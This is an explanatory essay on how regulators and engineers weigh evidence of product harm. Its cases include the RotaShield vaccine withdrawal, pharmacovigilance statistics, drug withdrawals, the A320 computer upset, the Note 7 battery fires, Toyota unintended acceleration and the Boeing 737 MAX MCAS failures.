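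CDC could not have known this in July 1999, but it could see when the infants fell ill. Coincidental illnesses should be about equally likely to begin on any day after a dose, but 11 of the 15 began on the third, fourth or fifth day. Reporting habits could explain some of this, because a doctor is more likely to suspect a vaccine given last week than one given two months ago. But a doctor would presumably be just as suspicious of an illness that began on the first or second day, and none of the reported cases began then. The timing was also useful because it did not depend on the number of doses or the background rate.

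Intussusception was already a suspected harm before the reports came in, so investigators had not picked it out of thousands of possible harms after seeing them. In the trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed it, against one of 4,633 who did not get the vaccine. The difference could easily have been chance, but three of the five had fallen ill about a week after a dose. The trials were much too small to settle the matter, since a risk of one extra case per 10,000 infants would produce only about one extra case in a trial of that size. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a 2004 retrospective, adds that VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine in the previous eight years.

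CDC also had early results from two studies that did not depend on voluntary reports. At Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider in northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 cases per 100,000 infants a year, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota the rate in the same week was 292. The similarity of the two rates is weak evidence, because the California rate came from one infant and the Minnesota rate from three. After adjusting for age, the California researchers estimated that the vaccine multiplied the risk by 5.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 50, which ranges from a slight reduction in risk to a fiftyfold increase.

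CDC wrote that the data "suggest but do not establish" that the vaccine was the cause. It was concerned because three sources of evidence, though each was weak, all suggested a link. Waiting also carried little risk, because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. CDC expected better data within months, so it recommended postponing vaccination until November. The manufacturer stopped distributing the vaccine at the same time. In December, with infants already catching rotavirus, the same evidence might have led to a different decision.

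### What the larger studies found

CDC had started two bigger studies before it acted. One, a case-control study, compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who had not, and checked how many in each group had received the vaccine. Infants were 37 times more likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after a first dose than infants who had not received the vaccine, with a confidence interval from 12.6 to 110. The other, a cohort study, followed 463,277 children in health plans, 56,253 of whom had received the vaccine, and found a 30-fold increase in risk over the same days.

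These ratios are very large because few infants develop intussusception in any given five days. At the New York rate, about 0.7 in 100,000 would. Thirty times that is 21 in 100,000, or about one in 5,000, and the true figure is smaller because young infants have a lower background rate. CDC estimated one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. In October 1999, CDC's vaccine advisers withdrew their recommendation of RotaShield (CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*), and the manufacturer took it off the market. The advisers said their decision might not suit countries where rotavirus was more dangerous. But Yen and colleagues write that some developing countries were reluctant even to test a vaccine that the United States had dropped, and that those tests never took place.

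Some researchers doubted that RotaShield had caused any extra cases of intussusception overall. They compared hospital admissions for the condition across whole states before and after the vaccine was introduced. They found no appreciable increase in New York and a rise of between 1% and 4% in a group of ten states. One explanation was that RotaShield only triggered intussusception earlier in infants who would have developed it anyway. If so, vaccinated infants should have had fewer cases than unvaccinated infants in later months.

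The expert panel at the workshop called this idea intriguing but unproven. Follow-up of the children in the health plans counted against it, because vaccinated and unvaccinated infants had the same risk more than three weeks after a dose, although the numbers were small. A simpler explanation for the lack of a visible increase is that few infants had received the vaccine. A national survey put coverage at 12.8%, compared with the 28% assumed in the ten-state study. If 12.8% of infants faced an extra risk of one in 10,000, total cases would rise by only about 2.5%, which ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide.

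### A cause without a mechanism

Nobody has settled how RotaShield caused intussusception. Peter and Myers called the process "an enigma" in 2002. CDC scientists had examined bowel tissue from some of the infants with molecular methods and found no significant clues, though they had few samples. Experiments on mice were more suggestive. RotaShield contained live virus derived from a monkey strain, and a monkey strain of rotavirus made intussusception more common in mice that were already prone to it, while a cattle strain and a killed version of the monkey-derived vaccine did not.

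The leading idea is that the virus makes immune tissue in the bowel wall swell. *Research progress on the association between lymphoid hyperplasia and intussusception* describes how the swelling could form a lump that the bowel's contractions push into the next section. Surgeons found this kind of swelling in a piece of bowel they removed from one of the first 15 infants. But natural rotavirus infection has similar effects on the bowel, and researchers at the workshop had no evidence that it caused intussusception, apart from some Japanese case reports in the 1970s. Paul Offit, a vaccine researcher, suggested there that the monkey strain might be unusual, that a single large dose of virus might matter, or that natural infection might cause rare, unnoticed cases. Yen and colleagues still listed the mechanism as unknown in 2016.

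The panel concluded that RotaShield was the cause without knowing the mechanism, because the association was very strong, appeared in a narrow period after the dose, and held up in studies with different weaknesses. The next vaccines were harder to judge because regulators could not check them for a fault that had never been identified. They required trials of 60,000 to 70,000 infants for each one, large enough to reveal a risk as big as RotaShield's.

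Neither successor showed an increased risk in those trials. Later studies of millions of doses found an increase in some countries of about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, much smaller than their predecessor's. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2014) estimated 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses of RotaTeq, one of the two successors. At that rate, a trial of 70,000 infants, half of whom get the vaccine, would be unlikely to produce even one extra case.

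### Comparing reports with other reports

With many medicines, regulators do not know how many people were exposed, so they cannot calculate an expected number of cases. They can still ask whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. This is called disproportionality analysis, and one of the simplest measures is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). In this made-up example, a regulator suspects that drug X injures the liver:

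| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

Liver injury makes up five times as large a share of reports about drug X as of reports about other drugs, which is a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 5. Under a common rule, a drug and a harm are worth investigating as a pair if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance, is at least 4. Drug X easily meets these criteria, with a chi-square of about 60.

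The PRR is calculated from reports, and the table does not show how many people took drug X, so a PRR of 5 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury five times as likely. The PRR can also miss a real danger. Suppose drug X also causes a harmless rash and doctors send in 1,600 reports of it. Liver injury now accounts for only 20 of 2,000 reports, the PRR falls to 1, and the signal disappears, though the risk to the liver has not changed.

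Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. General news about a drug tends to increase all kinds of reports about it, which affects the ratio less than it affects the raw count, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). News about one harm inflates the number the regulator is watching, much as the television film did with the X-cars.

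*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of the method, treats disproportionality analysis as a first pass that shows regulators where to look, and notes that it rarely supports a regulatory decision by itself. It seems to work fairly well in that role. In a test EMA ran on old reports, the PRR could have detected safety problems earlier in about 54% of the cases where EMA staff had found an important adverse reaction, according to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*. Statisticians also ran a more elaborate screen of this kind on old VAERS data, and it flagged RotaShield as of February 1999, when there were only four reports.

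### Testing the data every week

Regulators want to catch dangerous products early, so they check the data repeatedly as cases come in. This makes ordinary significance tests unreliable, because even a harmless product will sooner or later have a few weeks with unusually many cases by chance. For a harmless product, a single test at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, but testing the growing total every week for a year and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance to roughly one in three.

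Sequential tests correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at 5%. One of them is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, and colleagues developed it for the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC network that draws weekly data from several US health care organisations. Each week, the analyst calculates how much better the cases so far fit a raised risk than no raised risk:

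likelihood ratio = (observed ÷ expected)^observed × e^(expected − observed)

Here e is about 2.718, and the analyst sets the ratio to 1 if there are no more cases than expected. The test is "maximised" because it uses whichever increase in risk fits the data best. If the analyst expected one case by now and has seen four, the best fit is four times the expected risk.

Four cases are about 13 times as probable under a fourfold risk as under no extra risk, which gives a ratio of about 13. An analyst who plans to continue until the expected total reaches ten cases needs a ratio of about 32 to raise the alarm, so four cases are not enough, but a fifth would take the ratio to 57. A single ordinary test would have flagged the fourth case, because a harmless vaccine would produce four or more cases only 2% of the time. The sequential test is slower to flag a problem, but the analyst can safely run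 it every week.

The idea of weekly monitoring came partly from RotaShield. *Active surveillance of vaccine safety* tested it on five years of records from four US health plans. The researchers followed the children vaccinated each week for four weeks and compared them with children of similar ages from before the vaccine came into use. *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination* (2014) later applied sequential analysis to Rotarix, the second of RotaShield's successors.

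Sequential testing does not correct a wrong background rate. If the true rate is twice what the analyst assumes, about twice as many cases as expected will occur after vaccination even if the vaccine is harmless. The likelihood ratio will rise as the data accumulate, and the test will almost certainly raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

### Confounding and too many comparisons

Confounding can make a dangerous product look safe or a safe product look dangerous. The infants who received RotaShield tended to come from better-off families, whose children already had a lower risk of intussusception. A simple comparison with other infants would therefore have understated the vaccine's danger.

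A product can also show a signal because of another medicine given at the same time. *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* searched an international database of reports and found signals for hepatitis B and pneumococcal vaccines as well as rotavirus vaccines. The hepatitis B and pneumococcal vaccines may contribute, but infants often receive them at the same appointment as the rotavirus vaccine, which could produce the same pattern even if the other two were harmless. Of the first 15 infants with intussusception after RotaShield, 13 had received another vaccine with it.

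Researchers can avoid much of the distortion caused by differences between patients by comparing each patient with himself or herself. In a self-controlled case series, they study only infants who had intussusception and check whether it began more often in the week after a dose than in other weeks. Family income and genes cannot distort the result because they are the same in both periods, although researchers still have to adjust for age. Yen and colleagues describe such a study of 750 infants at 67 Mexican hospitals. The risk in the first week after a first dose of Rotarix was about 6.5 times normal, which amounted to only 3.7 extra cases per 100,000 infants.

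Chance produces more false alarms like those among the thousand harmless heater models when a regulator checks every product for every possible harm. A database with 1,000 drugs and 1,000 kinds of harm contains a million pairs, so a test that wrongly flags only one harmless pair in a thousand would still leave about 1,000 false alarms to investigate. To reduce false alarms, EMA recommends requiring more reports instead of a higher ratio, because a medicine that slightly increases a common harm may never produce a high ratio.

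The same problem can occur within a single study. The Kaiser researchers estimated that RotaShield multiplied the risk by 1.9 over the whole period after vaccination, by 3.7 over three weeks and by 5.7 over one week. If they had tried many periods and reported only the one with the highest estimate, the result would have been weak evidence. But the earlier trials had already drawn attention to the first week. The most reliable protection is to test a suspicion on separate data, as CDC did when it followed up the voluntary reports with hospital and health-plan records.

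### The evidence behind drug withdrawals

Most withdrawn drugs never got such a thorough investigation. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) identified 95 drugs that at least one country had withdrawn between 1950 and 2013 partly because of deaths. For 79 of them (83%), the evidence came from case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. Only eight withdrawals relied on randomised trials and three on case-control studies.

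Case reports are weak evidence because they have no comparison group, and other researchers seldom follow them up. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a study of 63 suspected drug reactions that medical journals described in 1997. Nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported only three. A few case reports can still be convincing if the harm is otherwise very rare or closely follows the dose. Some withdrawals also produced evidence, as when asthma deaths fell markedly after New Zealand removed the asthma drug fenoterol from the market.

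*Drug Withdrawal Due to Safety* (Craveiro, Lopes and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern for 133 drugs withdrawn between 1990 and 2010 for any safety reason, including abuse and lack of effect. Individual reports contributed to 64.7% of those decisions and clinical trials to 18%. The drugs had been on sale for an average of 20.3 years, which is an underestimate because the researchers dated every drug introduced before 1963 to that year.

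Withdrawals have often been slow, even though regulators have relied on weak evidence. Of the 81 drugs in the Onakpoya study that had been launched since 1950, countries withdrew 31 within a year of the first reported death and 12 in the second year. The other 38, or 47%, stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death. This delay did not shorten over 60 years, even though doctors were reporting first deaths sooner after a drug's launch. Drugs that killed at normal doses took an average of four years to withdraw, and drugs that killed through overdose took 13. The researchers concluded that some deaths were avoidable and that regulators should consider suspending drugs early while they investigate.

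That conclusion is plausible, but the study cannot show how early regulators should act. It includes only drugs that some country eventually withdrew, so it does not measure how often a reported death led regulators to suspect a safe drug. The first death also looks more significant in hindsight than it did at the time, when it could easily have been a coincidence. For part of the measured delay, therefore, a careful regulator would not yet have suspected anything.

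Regulators have also lacked a clear rule for when suspicion should lead to action. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, reviewed how the FDA had handled four drugs with safety problems. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006) found that the FDA had no criteria for deciding which safety measures to take or when. The FDA called the conclusions reasonable.

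## Judging a claimed failure mechanism

If regulators had correctly identified RotaShield's failure mechanism, they could have checked its successors for the same fault. Engineers sometimes settle on a mechanism too early, and an authority that believes them may order the wrong repair and let a dangerous product back into use.

### Four tests

Suppose the technician who found the welded thermostat blames the alloy in its contacts. That claim should fit all the known fires and the absence of fires elsewhere. If a thermostat without the alloy also welds shut, the alloy cannot be the whole explanation.

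The claim should also predict failures that nobody has looked for yet. If the starting current melts the alloy, the technician should find half-melted contacts in heaters that contain it but have never caught fire, with the worst damage in those that owners switch on most often. A successful prediction is better evidence than a good explanation of past fires, because the technician can adjust an explanation to fit what has already happened.

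The technician should then be able to produce the failure on purpose under realistic conditions. If the contacts weld only at ten times the normal starting current, the technician has learned little about how the heaters fail in people's homes.

Finally, the failure should stop when the technician removes its supposed cause, but this is hard to check when failures are rare. If each heater has a chance p of failing in a year, the chance that n heaters all survive the year is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So even if 3,000 heaters with a new thermostat run for a year without a failure, the technician can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about one in 1,000.

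Few mechanisms have passed all four tests by the time an authority must decide. Even so, engineers can sometimes prevent the harm by blocking any one step they understand in the sequence that leads to it.

### One upset in flight

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it pitched nose-down without any command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent within about five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to preliminary findings on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes records of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

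The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control its pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue used the flight recorder to trace the dive to one of them and replaced it. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French air accident investigators (BEA), adds that the dive probably began as control switched from one ELAC to the other.

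Airbus then tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulics. It ruled out all but a single-event upset, according to *Single Event Upset*, an account by the Belgian space-weather centre STCE. In a single-event upset, a high-energy particle passes through a chip and flips a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Airbus concluded that one type of ELAC was vulnerable when it ran L104, a recent software version. In its public statement of 28 November, Airbus (2025) blamed "intense solar radiation".

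The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA both issued emergency directives the same day. They warned that, in the worst case, the computer could move the tail elevators so sharply that the aircraft broke up. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight, but could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026) replaced the emergency version in July 2026 and keeps these requirements.

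One upset with no deaths would have been almost worthless as a statistical signal, because nobody can estimate a useful failure rate from a single event. But every ELAC with L104 ran the same code, so a fault in one was probably present in all of them. The same reasoning applied to MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Knowing which computer was at fault also kept the order narrow. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US aircraft, but the agency estimated that only about 550 needed the change, at three hours of labour each. Worldwide, about 6,000 of some 11,300 A320-family aircraft were potentially affected. Industry sources told The National (2025) that about two-thirds of the affected aircraft needed only a return to earlier software, while hundreds might need new hardware and spend weeks on the ground. For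 most airlines the disruption was much shorter, and Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification by 1 December.

### What nobody knew about the A320

The solar explanation does not fit the timing well. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) reports that researchers at the University of Surrey found normal radiation for that altitude on the day of the upset and called the explanation "somewhat puzzling". STCE considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. The difference matters to an airline because cosmic rays arrive all the time, so grounding aircraft during solar storms would not avoid them.

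A strong solar storm on 11 November, when airlines were still flying with L104, raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. The directives issued two weeks later still cited only the October upset, which is weak evidence against the radiation theory. If the peak lasted several hours, each aircraft received only a few extra days' worth of ordinary exposure, and airlines had had just one known upset in all their time using L104.

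It was also unclear why older software would protect a chip from radiation. Engineers expect bits to flip and design around it, for example by storing three copies of important data or having several computers check each other. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), who has written safety-critical aircraft software, offers a guess: L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of its own. In its July 2026 directive, EASA still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

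Three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the ELAC's maker allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot glitch, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. If they are right, investigators have earlier failures to explain as well as the October upset.

So the mechanism was a fairly good guide to which aircraft were at risk but a poor guide to when they would fail. Daniels writes that going back to the earlier software resolved the problem, but a few months without another upset cannot prove this, because only one was known beforehand. The order was still sensible because the repair was quick and was made in software, so it did not depend on where the particle came from, or perhaps even on whether there was one. It did have a safety drawback, because Airbus had designed the removed update to protect against loss of control in flight,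 according to the headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

Airbus had addressed a failure before by blocking an intermediate step rather than the original cause. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 dived over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. STCE describes how one of the aircraft's three air-data units produced false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. Two false spikes about 1.2 seconds apart made the flight computers react as if the aircraft were about to stall. Nobody established why the unit produced the spikes, but Airbus could redesign the software so that they would no longer cause a dive.

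### Concorde

The authorities that suspended Concorde in August 2000 also acted on a mechanism that was only partly understood. On 25 July, a tyre on an Air France Concorde burst during take-off, probably after running over a piece of metal. At least one fuel tank was punctured, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed less than 90 seconds later. On 16 August, BEA and its British counterpart recommended suspending the aircraft's certificates of airworthiness, although they wrote that they had not fully established the damage sequence. The French and British authorities accepted the recommendation immediately.

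The investigators had good grounds for acting before they could explain the fire. They knew from past flights that burst tyres were "not an improbable event" on Concorde. No earlier burst had caused a fuel fire, but the crash showed that an ordinary burst could start one that the crew had no means of putting out. BEA's final report still describes the ignition and spread of the fire as "not fully understood". The engineers therefore protected against several steps in the accident sequence at once, with stronger tyres, linings inside the fuel tanks and reinforced wiring near the wheels.

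### How a lithium-ion battery catches fire

Investigators understand battery fires much better, but a good general explanation of how batteries burn can make it easy to overlook that no one knows why a particular battery caught fire.

A lithium-ion cell contains a positive and a negative electrode, usually thin sheets rolled or stacked together. A porous plastic film, the separator, keeps them apart. A flammable liquid, the electrolyte, soaks the layers and lets lithium ions move between the electrodes. An internal short circuit occurs when the electrodes touch, perhaps because a metal burr has pierced the separator. Current then rushes through the point of contact and heats it.

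The heat sets off chemical reactions that produce more heat. At around 100 °C, a protective layer on the negative electrode breaks down and the electrode begins to react with the electrolyte. At roughly 130 °C or above, the separator starts to melt, so the electrodes can touch over a larger area. At higher temperatures, many types of positive electrode break down and release oxygen. The electrolyte turns to gas, the cell swells and bursts, and the gas may ignite. The exact temperatures depend on the cell's materials.

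Whether a hot cell cools down or burns depends on a race between two quantities:

m × c × (rate of temperature rise) = Q(T) − k × (T − T₀)

Here m is the cell's mass and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree. Q(T) is the heat its reactions produce each second at temperature T, T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings, and k measures how easily heat escapes. Heat loss grows in proportion to the temperature difference, but heat production grows roughly exponentially. The cell enters thermal runaway when its reactions produce heat faster than the heat can escape, because each degree of warming then speeds up the reactions.

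In a made-up example, a cell in a room at 20 °C loses 0.05 watts of heat for each degree above room temperature. Its reactions produce 1 watt at 100 °C, and their output doubles with every further 10 °C. At 120 °C they produce 4 watts while the cell loses 5, so it cools. At 130 °C they produce 8 watts while the cell loses 5.5, so it keeps getting hotter until the reactions run out of material, even if the short circuit that first heated it stops.

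A burning cell can heat the one beside it past the same point and spread the fire through the battery. Designers can slow the spread with gaps, insulation or metal plates that carry heat away. These measures are useful against any internal short circuit, including one nobody can explain, and they became important in Boeing's 2013 redesign of the battery for its 787 airliner.

Engineers can easily reproduce thermal runaway by driving a nail through a cell, but this cannot show why cells in ordinary phones short-circuit or which phones are at risk. To learn that, they have to find the defect that causes the short circuit.

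### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 smartphone in August 2016 and within two weeks had received reports of phones catching fire. On 2 September it halted sales and announced that it would replace about 2.5 million phones. It had counted 35 cases, or about 24 for every million phones sold, and blamed a fault in the battery cells from one of its two suppliers. The replacements contained cells from the other supplier. Most phones in China already had those cells, so Samsung at first left most of them out of the recall.

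The replacement phones burned too. In early October, one began smoking aboard a Southwest Airlines plane at the gate in Louisville, Kentucky, and the crew evacuated the passengers. Within a week, Samsung had stopped making the Note 7 altogether.

In January 2017 Samsung reported the results of a much larger investigation, in which about 700 staff tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. They reproduced the fires and found two defects. In the first supplier's cells, the pouch was too tight at one corner and bent the negative electrode, which could bring the electrodes into contact. In the second supplier's cells, welding had left tall burrs on the positive electrode, which could pierce the separator. Some of those cells also lacked a strip of insulating tape. Outside laboratories hired by Samsung reached broadly the same conclusions.

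Samsung's first explanation was therefore partly right. The first supplier's cells were defective, and replacing them removed that defect. The mistake was to infer that the other cells were safe because nobody had found a fault in them.

A small test of the replacements would probably not have caught the mistake. If they failed as often as the first phones, at 24 per million over a few weeks, a test of 1,000 phones for a similar time would have had only about a 2% chance of producing a fire. A test of 200,000 would have produced about five. To find the fault before customers did, Samsung needed either a test on that scale or a close inspection of the second supplier's cells that did not assume they were sound.

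A company that finds a failure mechanism should ask whether it accounts for all the failures. Finding a defect in one batch is a good reason to recall that batch, but it is poor evidence that other batches are safe.

### NASA's search for a fault in Toyotas

Engineers investigating the Note 7 had burnt batteries to examine, but investigators of sudden acceleration in Toyota cars had thousands of complaints and often no physical trace of a fault. By 2010 Toyota had recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. Many complaints did not seem to fit either cause, and critics suspected the electronic throttle, which Toyota had introduced in the 2002 Camry to replace the mechanical link between pedal and engine.

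NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be responsible. NASA's engineers had full access to the design and software and focused on the 2005 Camry. Their findings appear in NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011).

The engineers began with the complaints. NHTSA had received 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration in all makes of car between 2000 and 2010, of which 3,054 concerned Toyotas. Reports were rare, typically about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles. The engineers found no consistent rise in reports when Toyota models switched to the electronic throttle, but they found that reports did rise when the problem was in the news. Publicity had distorted the X-car figures in the same way. More than half of the Camry reports described a large throttle opening with no known cause.

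The engineers then looked for ways the electronics could open the throttle that far without recording a fault code. They found two that were possible in theory.

The first required two electrical faults in the sensors that measure the position of the accelerator pedal. The car compares two signals from the pedal and restricts the throttle if they disagree too much, so the faults would have to produce the same signals as a real press of the pedal. NASA found that a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected the two signals in a pedal from a car whose owner had complained. Tests on a Camry showed that this fault could make the car jumpy and, in some conditions, disable a safety feature. But the throttle still closed when the driver released the pedal.

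A second fault of exactly the right kind could in theory have made the car accelerate by itself. NASA, which could partly reproduce this mechanism, tested it by predicting that if such faults were common, many cars with only the first fault would have recorded fault codes. Toyota's warranty data showed no such pattern.

The second possibility was a software malfunction that opened the throttle without disrupting the rest of the engine control or being detected by the monitoring system. NASA searched more than 280,000 lines of code with several automated tools and found no path that would cause this. It also took six cars whose owners had complained and exposed them to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

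NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but wrote that its failure to find proof of an electronic cause "does not mean it could not occur". The public statements were less careful. Koopman (2014), a software safety expert who testified against Toyota, quotes the US transport secretary, Ray LaHood, as saying "the verdict is in". US Department of Transportation officials did acknowledge sticking and trapped pedals as known mechanical causes.

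How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to find the fault. If an electronic fault struck one car in 100,000 each year, testing six cars for a month would have about one chance in 200,000 of revealing it. Cars whose owners had complained might be more prone to the fault, but probably not enough to make such a test conclusive. NASA's stronger evidence came from deliberately creating faults and from reading the code. That evidence depended on how well the engineers understood the system, and part of their understanding came from Toyota.

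### The trial in Oklahoma

In 2007, Jean Bookout, aged 76, was driving a 2005 Camry when it sped down a motorway exit ramp in Oklahoma and crashed. She was badly injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. At the trial in October 2013, the plaintiffs called Michael Barr, an expert in embedded software who had studied Toyota's code for longer than NASA had.

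In slides on the case, Barr (2013) disputes two of the protections that NASA had relied on. NASA believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, and that the software kept spare copies of critical data. Barr says the memory had no such hardware protection and some critical data had no copy. Software could also overwrite its own data if it ran out of space in a part of memory called the stack. Barr says NASA had been told that less than half of the stack was in use.

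Barr based his proposed failure mechanism on these weaknesses. Corrupted memory could stop one of the processor's programs, which the court called Task X to protect Toyota's secrets. Task X controlled the throttle and much else, so if it stopped, the throttle might stay open whatever the driver did with the accelerator. Barr testified that this was more likely than not the cause of the crash, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota. Koopman argued that the software was unsafe in general because it had more than 10,000 global variables, which are pieces of data that many parts of a program can change. The car also left 150 feet of skid marks, which Koopman took as a sign that the throttle was open while Bookout was braking.

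The jury found against Toyota on 24 October. It awarded $1.5 million for each victim and concluded that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard", as Barr recounts in a post republished by Benjaminson (2014). Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

The verdict did not establish that software caused the other accidents, or even prove beyond doubt that it caused this one. Engineers who discussed the case in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* disagreed about how much the evidence showed. One wrote that the experts had found plausible ways for the software to cause unintended acceleration, but nothing that directly linked those faults to the crash. The skid marks are useful evidence against the theory that Bookout was pressing only the accelerator, but a trapped or sticking pedal could also explain them.

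Barr's evidence considerably weakens NASA's reassurance because it undermines assumptions behind the software analysis. But it does not establish a complete mechanism, because nobody could show that Task X had stopped in Bookout's car. NASA had noted that neither the car nor any diagnostic tool could record the state of the software just before an unintended acceleration. Either a corrupted bit or a driver pressing the wrong pedal might therefore leave no evidence to examine later.

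Letting the brake override the accelerator was a remedy that did not require settling the dispute. NASA observed that it gives the driver a broad defence against unwanted engine power, whether the source is electronic, mechanical or in the software. In response to the study, NHTSA considered a rule requiring such a system in new cars.

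## The evidence that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA understood most of the failure mechanism within ten days of the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, but let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX only after a second crash in March 2019, and its order cited a resemblance between the two crashes without mentioning the faulty flight-control software that contributed to both. People often cite the grounding as a suspension based on a known failure mechanism because of the software's role, but the dates do not fit that account well.

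### How MCAS could crash an aircraft

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions, so that the MAX would feel like earlier 737s and pilots would need little extra training. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how MCAS went wrong.

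MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle is too steep, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. When the sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS reacted as though the aircraft were close to stalling. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose for up to ten seconds at a time. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Flaps are panels that pilots extend from the wings for take-off and landing. Pilots retract them soon after take-off, so MCAS could wrongly lower the nose while the aircraft was still near the ground.

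A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. If the pilot did not fully reverse each movement, the stabiliser moved further out of position and the controls became harder to pull back. To end the cycle, the crew had to flip two cutout switches that disconnected the electric motor, and then adjust the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel.

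The crew had to work this out amid misleading warnings. The same false reading could set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and make the speed and altitude displays disagree. The alert for a disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors worked on fewer than 20% of MAX aircraft. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had removed it from the flight manual with the FAA's approval.

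### The warning to pilots

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. MCAS, an automated system that pushes the aircraft's nose down, had activated more than 20 times. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which warned that a falsely high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". The directive told crews to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches.

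The directive therefore described nearly the whole sequence from faulty sensor data to crash, but it did not name MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft and later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". It did not give pilots a clear idea of what MCAS did, and the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked.

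FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash and began asking Boeing detailed questions only in January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) refers to seven safety issues that investigators eventually identified as playing a role in the two crashes.

Even so, the FAA knew enough to want a redesign. It later told the committee that it had decided on one by the time it issued the directive, although on 13 November it and Boeing said publicly only that they were evaluating the need for changes (The Business Standard's *Events in Boeing's 737 MAX crisis*). Until new software was ready, pilots would have to stop the failure sequence themselves. Later that month a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software might take about six weeks.

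The MAX directive was a much weaker safeguard than the A320 repair of 2025 because it depended on startled pilots responding correctly within seconds in flight. Airlines made the A320 repair on the ground.

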